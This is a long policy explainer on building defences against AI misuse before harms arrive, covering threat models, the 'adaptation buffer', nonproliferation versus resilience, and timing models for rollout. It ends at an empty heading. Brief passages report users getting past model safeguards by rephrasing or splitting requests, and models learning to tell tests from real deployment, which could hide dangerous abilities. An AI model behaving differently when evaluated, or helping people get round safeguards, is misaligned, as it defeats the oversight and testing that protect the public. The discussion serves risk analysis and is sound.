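# Preparing defences against AI risks before they materialise, and choosing which risks to prepare for

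## What it means to prepare for an AI risk in advance

Preparing for an AI risk in advance means building protections against harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, before those harms occur. This is possible because people can describe some of these harms early. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief, and a model that answers expert questions in virology might help a novice make a pathogen. Protections built before such harms occur are called *advance defences*. Examples include faster software repair at power companies and checks on who can order synthetic DNA.

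Most methods for preparing for AI risks come from older fields, mainly cybersecurity, public health and disaster planning. Treating them as a distinct part of AI safety is newer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made "societal resilience" a fourth pillar of their research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling those systems after release. They reasoned that growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

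### Identified, under way or unknown

An *identified risk* is a harm that has not yet happened at the feared scale but whose causal path someone can already describe. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such a description a threat model in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. In their threat model for critical infrastructure, a small terrorist group uses a future AI system to attack a target such as a power grid. The attack damages the grid or takes it offline, and people die because they lack power. State-level attackers have already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities without AI, but AI could put such attacks within reach of groups that fear retaliation less than states do.

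In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect some risks to arise unpredictably from the way AI systems interact with each other and with the institutions around them. Nobody can design a specific defence against a risk without knowing how it might arise, so preparation for unknown risks has to be general: spare capacity, practised emergency teams and some way of noticing surprises.

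Preparing for a risk also differs from responding to harm already under way. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the British Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) listed deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) that criminals already use for fraud, and "nudification" tools that they use for blackmail. He then said the country "must also prepare for" serious incidents in which AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, go beyond their instructions. Fraud victims need help now, but there is still time to build defences before a major agent incident, and Narayan announced a specialist capability to respond to one.

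Cyberattacks fall on both sides of this line. In August, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that a wave of AI-aided attacks had followed years of warnings about weaknesses in basic utilities. By November, Switzerland had confirmed five cases in which attackers used AI agents, the first known there. Four of the attacks worked, and two of those four hit critical infrastructure, according to *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026). That same month, the European Commission took some services offline to contain an AI-assisted attack, though *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reported no evidence of a data breach. None of these attacks left a city without electricity. The definition therefore depends heavily on the words "at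 the feared scale", and anyone who uses it has to specify that scale.

Work on present AI harms competes for money with work on future ones, but it can also help society prepare for them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues point out that a society gets few chances to practise recovering from large disruptions. They want work on today's AI harms partly for what society can learn from it before greater harms arrive.

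### Avoid, defend, remedy

Once someone has mapped a path to harm, the next step is to find places to block it. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path into five stages: development, when a developer creates a capability; diffusion, when it reaches users; use, when somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm; initial harm, the first harmful event that follows; and impact, the wider consequences of that event.

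The running example is spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to staff at an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if the messages work and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies the company's weapons or learns to exploit their weaknesses.

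Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying" for measures that act on development or diffusion. For example, a company might train its model to refuse harmful requests, release it in stages, or keep it on the company's own servers so that the company can cut off abusive customers. Adaptation measures take the capability and its spread as given and change the rest of society. Bernardi and colleagues compare this split to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also adjust to whatever warming happens anyway, and they recommend both kinds of measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, also recommends both and adds that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them.

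Adaptation comes in three kinds. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly, so that less of it happens. *Defence* assumes that somebody makes the attempt and lowers the chance, or the extent, of the initial harm. *Remedy* assumes that the initial harm occurs and limits what follows. (Defence in this narrow sense is only one part of advance defence, which covers all three.)

To avoid an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, states can deter attackers by agreeing to trace and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. A utility can defend itself by using AI tools to find vulnerabilities (flaws an intruder could exploit) in its software and installing patches to fix them. A city can prepare a remedy by giving its hospitals backup power and rehearsing how to restart the grid.

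The boundaries between the stages are not always clear. Bernardi and colleagues put the detection of intruders under avoidance and networks for sharing threat information under defence, but one could argue for the reverse. They accept that people can map the same events onto the stages in several equally valid ways, and they do not claim that any measure they list is worth its cost. The framework is best used as a checklist. For instance, a planner who has listed only defences can see that nobody has planned for their failure.

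### The main forms of advance defence

*Detection* means noticing an attack, an outbreak or a fake early enough to act. Health agencies monitor for unusual disease, security teams watch networks for odd behaviour, and platforms run software that flags AI-generated images. Detection stops little by itself, so its value depends on how well people respond.

*Hardening* means changing a system so that attacks on it fail or do less damage. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, patch faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, and restrict who can reach critical systems (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). Hardening can also remove a whole class of flaws. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds a project to translate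 old C programs into Rust, which would eliminate a common family of memory errors.

*Screening* puts a check at a chokepoint, a place an attacker has to pass through. The standard physical example is DNA synthesis. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This check works even if an AI model with no safeguards helped with the design, provided the attacker has to buy from a supplier that screens. Similarly, social media platforms can require proof that a human is opening each account, which makes it harder to run a propaganda campaign through thousands of automated accounts.

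Plans for *response and recovery* are based on the assumption that some threats will get past other defences. A company with backups disconnected from its network can rebuild its systems after a ransomware attack without paying the ransom. Governments stockpile vaccines and protective equipment in case of an outbreak. The Five Eyes agencies tell leaders to "assume breaches will occur" and to test their plans and train their teams beforehand.

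Together these measures build *resilience*, the capacity of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. This definition is close to the one Bengio and colleagues use in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bernardi and colleagues instead use the word for society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition centred on how well communities cope with outside stresses. It also proposes measuring resilience by first hypothesising the causal chains that lead to a shock, which ties even this general quality to particular threats.

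### One threat or many

Some defences work against a single threat. DNA screening does not stop hackers, and a vaccine for one virus may not protect against the next. Other defences work against several threats. A universal flu vaccine would cover many strains, and protective equipment helps in an outbreak whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or a market. Requiring a second proof of identity at login hinders intruders whether or not they use AI. The Five Eyes agencies say that the actions they recommend "are not new".

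Broad measures protect against having picked the wrong risk, since they are useful even if the feared AI attack never comes. They are also almost the only measures that help against unknown risks. But the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that, as Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report, each organisation has reason to spend too little on it. And where a path to harm has a single bottleneck, as making a pathogen may have at the DNA supplier, a targeted check is probably the better choice.

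Broad preparation also has to cover the links between systems. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* finds a similar gap in British planning, which covers a power cut, a cyberattack or a biochemical hazard individually but includes little for several of them at once or for one setting off another.

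### The timeline

Most AI capabilities do not reach everyone at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys more performance than before, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. Dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first at a few large developers and spread afterwards. A developer can make a capability widely available sooner by publishing its model's parameters, but it cannot take them back.

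Defenders can prepare for a dangerous capability in the time between its first demonstration or clear forecast and its wide availability. Helen Toner calls this period the *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, where she favours using it over restricting access indefinitely. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and temporary limits on access make it end later. Defenders have to time their work around four moments in the course of a risk.

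| Moment | Example: AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Where the defence should stand |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | Bernardi and colleagues publish their threat model in 2024 | Design under way |
| First shown | Anthropic, an AI developer, blocks an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models | Tests against the real capability, then rollout |
| Widely available | Anyone can download a model that does the same | Most of those who need the defence are using it |
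| First serious harm | An attack shuts down a power grid | Response and recovery plans in use |

Rollout is the part most easily forgotten. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy that gives selected defenders a powerful model before the public gets it. Protection begins only when they finish deploying it, at time T_P. The head start is therefore useful only if

T_P < min(T_S, τ),

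where T_S is the moment sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute and τ is the date of public release. A defence that exists but sits uninstalled on both dates has missed the window. *Rollout time*, from the moment a defence exists until most of those who need it are using it, can be long. Industrial equipment has slow update cycles, and Bernardi and colleagues recall that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

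The four moments need not come in this order. A criminal group may steal a model or buy access to a comparable one, and cause serious harm before such models are widely available. Toner raises the possibility that somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Even in the ordinary case the buffer may be short, since open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, according to the Singapore Consensus. The Five Eyes agencies, forecasting how the newest models will affect cyber risk, wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

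Toner limits the argument to misuse by people. If the danger is that humans lose control of the most advanced system, its developer may be the first exposed, and the delay before the capability spreads gives nobody extra time to prepare.

### The choice

Nobody can prepare for every AI risk, partly because funding is limited. The British government's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in total, in grants of up to £200,000, for projects that safeguard societal systems, whereas private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. Some funders have pledged more than the Institute, most notably the OpenAI Foundation with $25 billion, but that money is also for other causes. Skilled people and managers' attention are scarce too. If a water utility's staff spend a month replacing old control software, they can't do other work in that time.

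For every candidate on the list, it is uncertain whether the harm would come at all, whether the defence would be in place by then, and whether it would work. If each has an even chance, independently of the others, the defence prevents the harm in one case out of eight, so it is worthwhile only if it costs little or the harm would be very large. Real estimates are much less certain than this. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks, and they add that targeted measures are hard to design without knowing which risks are most likely or most severe.

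Governments deciding when to act on an AI risk face what has been called an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting improves the information, but each month of waiting uses up a month of the adaptation buffer.

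## The arguments for preparing, restricting access or waiting

Most people in this debate agree that AI will probably make some very harmful attacks easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. Toner accepts all of this but rejects the remedy that advocates of restriction propose. People disagree about whether, before the capability becomes widespread, society should build protections, limit who has access to it, or wait for better evidence. Hardly anyone recommends only one of these, so much of the argument is about how much to rely on each and how long a restriction can last.

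### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

*Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they protect against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he doubted that bans could stop dangerous technologies. He argued that if a technology promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it, and no ban will be perfectly enforced. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine, because a single violation could destroy the biosphere.

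Bostrom argued that governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops and sometimes which comes first. He therefore wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences are in place before many independent powers can attack. In biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

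In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but still benefit him. He also thinks it plausible that public opposition, without an outright ban, made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extended the protective side of the proposal to safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, defines the three terms in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, which is based partly on the paper. A *safety technology* changes the risky technology itself, such as the coded locks added to American nuclear weapons from the 1960s. A *defensive technology* reduces the damage without changing the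 risky technology, as airbags do in cars. A *substitute technology* provides the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Sandberg considers research on making AI systems well-behaved a clear case for the approach, because powerful AI could be disastrous if it arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Sandbrink et al. (2024) later published the paper in a journal under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They still held that the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change its timing. They judged both to be "sometimes viable".

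Timing is the easier condition to meet. Sandberg points to solar power, which governments and companies kept improving for years while it was too expensive to compete. The price of a solar module fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled, a rate at which ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90 per cent. But people want electricity whether or not they worry about the climate, and a defence against an attack that has not happened has fewer willing buyers. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when harm to the customer is immediate and visible. Three of the first commercial jets, the de Havilland Comets, crashed in their first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by third parties, as it is for most of the risks in this debate.

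Sandberg also argues that promoting a technology is politically easier than stopping one. A ban fails if any one actor ignores it, whereas a protective technology needs only one funder. If twenty laboratories each have an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking a ban, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Likewise, if twenty funders each have an independent one-in-ten chance of backing a useful defence, the chance that somebody pays for it is about 88 per cent. But if the "defence" is in fact dangerous, one enthusiastic funder is enough to do the damage.

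Foresight is the harder condition to meet. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him publishing the work, and American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. A grant committee can make the same mistake. Nielsen adds cases where people disagree even after the fact about whether a technology is protective. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, although a shield looks defensive. In 2002 Bostrom's own list of technologies to speed up included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the latter partly because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective.

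In response to such cases, Nielsen asks for repeated assessments by independent people, though he admits he is tempted to give up on long-range foresight and respond only to problems that are imminent or well modelled. Sandberg replies that unreliable foresight still has some value. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Well before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

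Sandberg's reply works better for advance defences than for technology policy in general. An identified risk comes with a described path to harm, so a planner has to judge only whether a particular measure would block a step on that path, not whether a technology will be good for the world over fifty years. For example, a water company can judge whether disconnecting its pumps from the internet would stop an attacker from reaching them remotely.

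### Keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands

*Nonproliferation* means keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands by restricting chips, model weights (a model's trained parameters) or access. The fullest case for it is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI data company founder Alexandr Wang. They worry about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far worse with AI guidance on designing, making and spreading a pathogen.

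Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on attackers having the advantage in the areas that matter most. An engineered pathogen copies itself while scientists are developing a vaccine, and many viruses have no cure. Critical infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", in which known flaws stay open for years or even decades because the system cannot stop running, its supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. They accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. They conclude that people should freely share dual-use technologies (those useful for both protection and attack) that favour defenders, and restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

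They propose three kinds of control:

- *Compute security* treats advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers need licences, inspectors check that the chips are where the records put them, and the chips themselves can report their location and shut down if somebody moves them to a forbidden country.
- *Information security* protects model weights and research secrets from thieves and from employees who might leak them.
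- *AI security* makes the models that companies offer to the public harder to misuse. Companies train them to refuse, filter what goes in and out, and verify customers who want access to sensitive capabilities such as advanced virology.

They also want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model with the abilities of an expert virologist.

This is a more limited programme than its comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorists and insiders. They do not try to protect them from a superpower's spies, because they think this is implausible and would probably drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They layer the controls because they expect each one to fail sometimes, and they cite AI systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past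 the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in the safety report. They say attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps.

### How long a restriction can last

Toner's reply first distinguishes two possible targets for policy. A *frontier target* is whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so only a few rich developers can afford to build frontier models, while the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker who can already black out a city doesn't need a more advanced model.

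She asks the reader to imagine that nuclear weapons worked this way, so that each year a bomb needed less uranium at a lower level of enrichment. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. With AI, she writes, it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing a high-end gaming chip.

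Some arithmetic shows how little a tighter control might add. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor *f* each year, a group whose budget is *B* can afford something that first cost *C* after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f) years.

The image classifier that Pilz and colleagues described became about 200 times cheaper to train in four years, or nearly four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a group with a thousandth of the original developer's budget could afford to train an equivalent model in a little over five years. A control that made computing ten times more expensive for that group would delay it by about 21 months. Training costs for language models may not fall at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that the group has to train its own model, which it would not need to do if somebody published the weights of a suitable one.

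Some advocates of open-source AI conclude from this that restriction is oppressive and futile. Toner thinks this leaves the original problem unsolved, since the dangerous capability is still on its way. Developers tend to keep their newest models private for a while before open equivalents appear. She favours this delay, along with limited measures to extend it, and wants the time used to finish large defensive projects, such as retraining infrastructure operators and expanding disease monitoring.

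She also considers the suggestion that restricting access to frontier models would be enough, because defenders with the newest model could always beat attackers with an older one. She expects this to work to some extent in some cases. Stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for economic recovery do not depend on defenders having a better model, which is one reason she treats better defensive AI as only part of the preparation.

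Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. But they write, at least in the April 2025 version of their paper, that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to increase resilience. On that reading, both sides want to gain time and use it to build defences, but they differ over urgency. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mostly on the controls and suggest that policymakers may become more willing to pay for resilience once AI is prominent and the economy is growing. Toner wants several ambitious projects under way now.

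Patch lag is a problem for both preparing and restricting access. If some power stations need a decade to replace their control software, an adaptation buffer of a year or two will not protect them. That is an argument for stronger restrictions, but falling costs are most likely to defeat restrictions that have to last that long. Neither strategy works for such systems unless the software can be replaced faster or the systems can be protected without a patch, such as by disconnecting the equipment.

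Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also does not extend her argument to loss of control of AI, because people have long experience of adapting to tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. For that risk, she finds some of the proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues promising, because they would apply to frontier models. Export controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for a leading model.

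She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation have this second danger in mind. When she presses them, they often say that they are at least as worried about an AI takeover as about terrorism, and that they expect restrictions to matter only briefly because progress will be so fast. She would object less if they said so openly.

### Resilience as ordinary government

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal" technology, which will change the economy gradually because organisations take a long time to adopt it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that slow adoption is no reason to worry less about misuse, since attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who holds that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government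 action, including limits on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan give three criteria for calling an intervention extraordinary. It tends to restrict an activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm. It places the burden on people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. These are matters of degree, and the more of them a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing before release scores low on these criteria. They consider chip export controls modest, since countries often restrict sensitive exports. A licensing system that let the government decide which models anyone may publish would score high, and they believe that serious enforcement of nonproliferation would lead to such a system.

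The marks help in judging how much justification a measure needs, but they do not neatly separate restriction from resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders. That too is a precaution against an anticipated attack, and it burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. It is easier to accept because the burden is small, the check is narrow, and it helps against biological threats whether or not AI is involved.

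They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One technical breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they propose several layers, but all of those layers restrict access to the model. Once a sufficiently capable model is free to download, an attacker doesn't need to steal weights or open an account with a company that checks customers, and may not need many chips. Offline backups and vaccine stockpiles don't depend on restricting access, so adding them gives more protection than adding another access control.

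Kapoor and Narayanan cite software security as evidence that resilience works. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they could use the same tools with deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues say about patch lag. The software record is good evidence about companies that can patch quickly and about damage that people can repair afterwards. It is weaker evidence about old industrial equipment and almost no evidence about an engineered pandemic. For biology, the better argument is that an attacker still has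 to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill, and governments can put checks on some of those steps now.

Governments do little to build resilience, partly because its benefits are diffuse, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Kapoor and Narayanan add that it requires many institutions to act together. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local utilities have to receive information they can use. In the United States, decades of accumulated procedure and veto points have made this hard. The executive branch can issue an order to a handful of AI companies on its own, and doing so is also satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that created the risk.

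This explanation is convincing, but it creates a problem for the people who offer it. If the American government is too weak to build resilience in ordinary times, a strategy that depends on that government may fail for the same reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the government will need to repair its policymaking anyway, for AI and for whatever comes next. They may be right, but nobody knows whether the government can do so within one adaptation buffer. Toner's point that state and local governments, companies and individuals can all contribute helps somewhat, since a hospital can test its backups without waiting for Congress.

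### Waiting for evidence

AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks comes in slowly, which creates an evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, give an example of how an early rule can become outdated. Some governance schemes decide which models need extra precautions based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, so a threshold based on training may miss some of the systems it was meant to catch.

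Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to defending an evidence-first position, at least on restrictions. They do not rule out precaution, but they ask for a stronger justification when there is no clear evidence that the harm will occur, or will occur as predicted. Their best historical support comes from encryption. In the 1990s the American government, fearing that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The fear was reasonable, since some criminals do use encryption, but lasting restrictions would have weakened one of the most important defensive technologies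 of the following decades.

Bostrom argues the opposite for the most extreme risks. A society cannot learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that ends it, so waiting for a demonstration is "decidedly not an option". But this reasoning can be used to justify drastic action. In his own example, a dangerous form of nanotechnology is about to spread, and he concludes that a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refuses to regulate it. If the prediction were wrong, the coalition would have started a war to prevent a danger that did not exist.

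In a milder example of acting first, states agreed in 1995 to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg reports that the ban has held up fairly well and interest in such weapons appears low. He finds that bans work best when few people want the technology, when it needs large, visible facilities, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. AI models that help with hacking fit these conditions poorly, because many people want them for legitimate reasons.

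The case for waiting also depends on evidence emerging in the meantime, which is doubtful for AI. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private, and test results often fail to predict what happens in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from actual deployment, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. A government that only waits may therefore know little more in two years. It would learn more by requiring developers to disclose incidents, giving outside researchers legal protection and funding trials. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers among the measures that both sides of their debate already support, though they had yet to see concrete federal action on them.

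How much evidence a measure needs should depend on what would be lost by adopting it if the feared harm never came. A hospital that tests its backups would waste very little, because backups also help after a fire or an ordinary ransomware attack. A licensing regime for AI models, however, could deprive many people of useful tools and be hard to dismantle. Kapoor and Narayanan follow this logic when they set a high bar for restricting companies but want investment in resilience to start now. Expensive defences against a single threat are harder to judge, because starting early has some value, but so does waiting, since the threat may change.

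### When preparation does harm

Besides wasting money, preparing for a risk can make people less safe, most clearly by helping attackers.

Defensive research on AI, such as work on tools for finding software flaws, is often dual-use. Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, explains why this matters most in biology. He draws on a comparison of attackers and defenders by RAND, an American research organisation. Pathogens spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines. One vial of a pathogen costs far less than billions of doses of vaccine. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans, and the defender has to be ready for all of them. The attacker can also keep trying, while someone defending a population against a pandemic has to succeed every time. But defenders have more money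 and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open.

A tool that helps both sides equally can therefore leave defenders worse off. Software that designs new proteins may speed up vaccine design and pathogen design by the same amount, but only the pathogen spreads by itself. Bostrom had called such developments neutral, but Moulange's argument is more persuasive in a field that already favours the attacker.

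He wants people to choose biological defences that give attackers little or nothing, rather than stop building defences altogether. Examples include methods for telling whether a pathogen was engineered and which laboratory it came from. These methods may deter attackers who expect to be traced, and they are of no use in making a weapon. For doubtful cases he recommends questions devised by Jason Matheny, a former director of the American intelligence community's research agency. Before funding a technology, a sponsor should estimate how long a rival state or a well-funded terrorist group would each take to turn it into a weapon after learning of it. These estimates are subject to the same limits of foresight as any others, but making them at least requires somebody to write down how an attacker could use the technology.

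A defence can also create false security. Scientists may release an AI tool and announce that it will transform pandemic preparedness without checking whether vaccine developers need it, whether it improves on what they have, or whether they can run it. Moulange would like randomised trials of how much such tools help defenders, like the existing trials of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. Sandberg's example of nuclear locks shows a similar problem. Officials ordered the military to fit them, but resentful commanders delayed for years, and even then the military may deliberately have set the codes to a row of zeros. If so, a count of the weapons with locks would have overstated how many were secure.

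Finally, people who feel protected may take greater risks. The standard example is a missile shield. A country that thinks it can stop most incoming missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so its rival has more reason to expect a first strike and perhaps to act before it comes. This concern led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences by treaty in 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a deliberate choice to remain vulnerable.

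This applies to some AI defences much more than to others. A hospital with good backups does not become more aggressive, and no rival has reason to attack it before the backups are ready. But an AI developer that believes power companies have closed their worst vulnerabilities has less reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking, and competitors give it a reason to hurry. If it is wrong, most of the damage would fall on the power companies and their customers. A developer that wants to rely on other people's defences should therefore check, before setting a release date, how many of them have been installed and tested.

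## Models of when to start and where to spend

How many power companies will have installed a defence by a given date depends largely on when somebody started building it. The simplest model of that decision comes from cryptography. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that large quantum computers will break the public-key encryption now in use, and that systems holding long-lived secrets have to switch to new encryption soonest. Cryptographers know the reasoning as *Mosca's inequality*. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to move every system to new encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the old kind. Preparation is late if

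x + y > z.

The secrecy term x matters because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, that replacing its encryption takes 8 years, and that the attack becomes possible in 15 years. The last records sent under the old encryption go out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18, three years after the attack becomes possible, so the hospital is already late in replacing its encryption.

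### When to start

For most AI risks the secrecy term drops out, because an attacker who obtains a hacking model in two years' time cannot use it to black out a city today. (It comes back for harms that feed on stored material, such as stolen files that nobody has yet had time to search.) What remains is build time B, rollout time R and the time W until the dangerous capability is widely available. A defence is late if

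B + R > W.

Take a tool that finds and replaces unsafe control software at water utilities, again with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Build time, B | 6 months |
| Rollout time until nine in ten utilities use the tool, R | 18 months |
| Time until anyone can download a model that attacks such software, W | 18 months |

The utilities need 24 months and have 18, so they will be six months late even if work starts today. But if installation goes at a steady pace, about 60 per cent of them will have the tool by month 18, and a sensible agency would have started with those that serve the most people. The agency could close the gap by installing early versions while engineers finish the rest, or a developer could hold back its model for another six months.

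In this inequality a month saved on rollout is worth exactly as much as a month of extra warning. That stops being true once the dates are uncertain. For defenders given a head start, Commey puts the chance of finishing before attackers or the public get an equivalent model at

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the early-access period. Suppose defenders take 24 months on average, attackers take 12, and the period lasts 12. The chance of finishing in time is then 26 per cent. Doubling the period to 24 months raises it to only 32 per cent, and no period, however long, can raise it above 33 per cent, because by then the attackers have usually found something else. Halving the deployment time raises it to 43 per cent. The formula assumes that defenders are equally likely to finish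 in any month, which is unrealistic for a rollout with a schedule, but the limit on what withholding can achieve does not depend much on that detail.

New capabilities also keep arriving while defenders are still dealing with the last one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. It argues that defenders will not necessarily fall behind even if changes come every six months and a response takes two years. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. For example, a utility that has disconnected its pumps from the internet does not need a new plan for each new hacking model. A developer may also delay deployment until better controls are ready, and some changes are small compared with the existing safety margin.

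### How much to spend

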